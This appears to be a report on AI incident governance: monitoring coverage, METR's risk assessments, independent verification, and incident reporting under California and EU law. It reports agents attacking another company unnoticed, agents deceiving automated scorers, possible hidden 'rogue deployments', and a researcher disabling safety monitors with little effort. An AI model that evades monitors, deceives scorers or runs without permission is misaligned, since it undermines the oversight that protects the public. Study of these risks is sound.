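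OpenAI's coverage should now be easier to assess because the company has stated a requirement. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning monitors must cover all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations that involve tools. For the more capable Astra models, they must also cover every use with tools. An outsider could ask what share of each category meets the requirement.

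### Independent verification

After Piper Alpha, Britain required offshore operators to have independent, competent people verify the parts of an installation that safety depends on. For AI, the broadest comparable exercise so far is METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them.

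METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not hide a large one from an active investigation or sustain it against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. The July incident fits these conclusions fairly well. Hundreds of agents attacked another company without OpenAI's knowledge, but staff stopped the evaluations once they began to investigate.

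The companies' monitors caught many real cases of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. The METR researcher who attacked Anthropic's monitoring disabled or fooled existing monitors with modest effort. METR still thought that current models would find this very hard, because monitors can read a model's reasoning but did not read the researcher's notes. If they had, they would have caught the researcher almost immediately. METR's view therefore depends on models continuing to write down their plans.

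METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes assessing these risks regularly instead of tying assessments to the release of a particular model. Assessors would examine a company's internal incidents, whether its agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up its research. They would also ask whether training might be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment, which would not show up in a count of incidents. A second exercise ran from August to October.

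METR takes no payment for these assessments, but companies give it access and free use of their models, and the companies can refuse. A law could change this arrangement. CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework* reported progress on SB 813, a California bill about independent verification organisations (IVOs).

Another proposal, included in the November plan for legislation by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, is to place outside evaluators inside the laboratories. The American nuclear regulator keeps resident inspectors at every operating power plant. They see ordinary working days as well as prepared visits, and the regulator limits how long they stay at one site to keep them from growing too close to its staff. Resident evaluators at an AI company could watch a stop drill or check a bypass without waiting for an invitation. Their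 access would also create another way for secrets to leak. METR disclosed two security incidents in August, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

### Shared investigations and reporting duties

The standard for measuring process safety grew out of a recommendation that investigators of one company's accident made to the whole industry. In July, METR proposed that AI companies systematically record their agents' misbehaviour and let independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst cases. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the researchers would ask which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the planned fixes would address its causes.

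The researchers would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. They might also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. This would provide direct evidence about training, which the July investigations lack. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, compared with the six days that METR and Redwood staff had at OpenAI.

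METR's Frontier Risk Report documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* traces 21 entries to recent Anthropic publications and three to an OpenAI post. The difference probably reflects how much each company publishes as well as how its agents behave, so ranking companies by such a list would put the most open ones at a disadvantage. METR also cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not detect or report.

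OpenAI took a step towards regular disclosure on 16 September, when it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The voluntary framework sets out which examples the company will report and what each report will include. It came with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was also introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues. Publishing minor cases makes Tier 2 and 3 records useful, but OpenAI still chooses which cases to publish.

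The law covers less than these reports do. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Such incidents include loss of control that causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt in the July incident, and the deception investigators found was aimed mainly at automated scorers, so it is debatable whether a company would have to report a similar incident.

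Companies can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Under the Act as adopted, the European Commission could begin fining providers of general-purpose models in August 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the reports go to authorities and not to the public. It also notes that OpenAI's agents filled a disused wiki with posts, which was misaligned behaviour but did not fit cleanly into any of the code's categories.

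The European deadlines run from the moment a company becomes aware of an incident. A company with poor monitoring may therefore go months without having to report an incident that a company with good monitoring would have to report within days. Regulators could correct for this by also asking how long each incident went unnoticed.

Neither reporting system provides an investigator like the U.S. Chemical Safety Board. Experts quoted by Common Dreams want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony after serious AI incidents and work with groups such as METR. Congress can also investigate, and IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* describes Senator Josh Hawley's plan for a subcommittee investigation, with 16 questions for OpenAI to answer by 1 October. Such an inquiry can establish who knew what, but a permanent body could also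 compare incidents across companies and check later whether its recommendations worked.

### Cost and paperwork

Some of these practices take far more time and resources than others. A small team could draw up a register and a bypass log within weeks. Monitoring every agent takes a lot of computing power, and pausing runs delays research. OpenAI says its response to the incident required substantial engineering work, "at significant cost and delays to frontier research".

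False alarms could make a strict stopping rule impractical. Suppose a company has a million agent runs a day and its monitor falsely raises a severe alarm in one of every 10,000. Responders would receive 100 false alarms a day, each of which could halt somebody's work, and they would soon start dismissing alarms. At one false alarm per million runs, they would receive one a day and could investigate each one properly. A company that wants a rule like OpenAI's needs to limit false alarms as well as misses, and may have to reserve automatic stops for clear signs such as an agent using an administrator's password.

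The other danger is that people keep the register up to date and neglect the barriers. In 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case, completed shortly before, was meant to identify such hazards. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the manufacturer, the defence ministry and the independent adviser had all failed to take the safety case seriously enough. They had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years.

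A good method does not prevent this either. Many of the examples in Hauge and Øien's guide come from Goliat, an oil platform in the Barents Sea. In October 2017, a year after the guide appeared, the Norwegian regulator ordered Goliat's operator to halt production until it had dealt with electrical equipment that might ignite gas. The regulator found the problem by examining the platform itself.

The same kind of spot check would suit AI companies. Suppose a register has 50 entries and 10 of them are wrong, perhaps because a monitor no longer covers the workload listed for it. An auditor who picks 10 entries at random and runs the test for each has a 92% chance of finding at least one error. If the company chooses the 10 entries, the auditor may find none.
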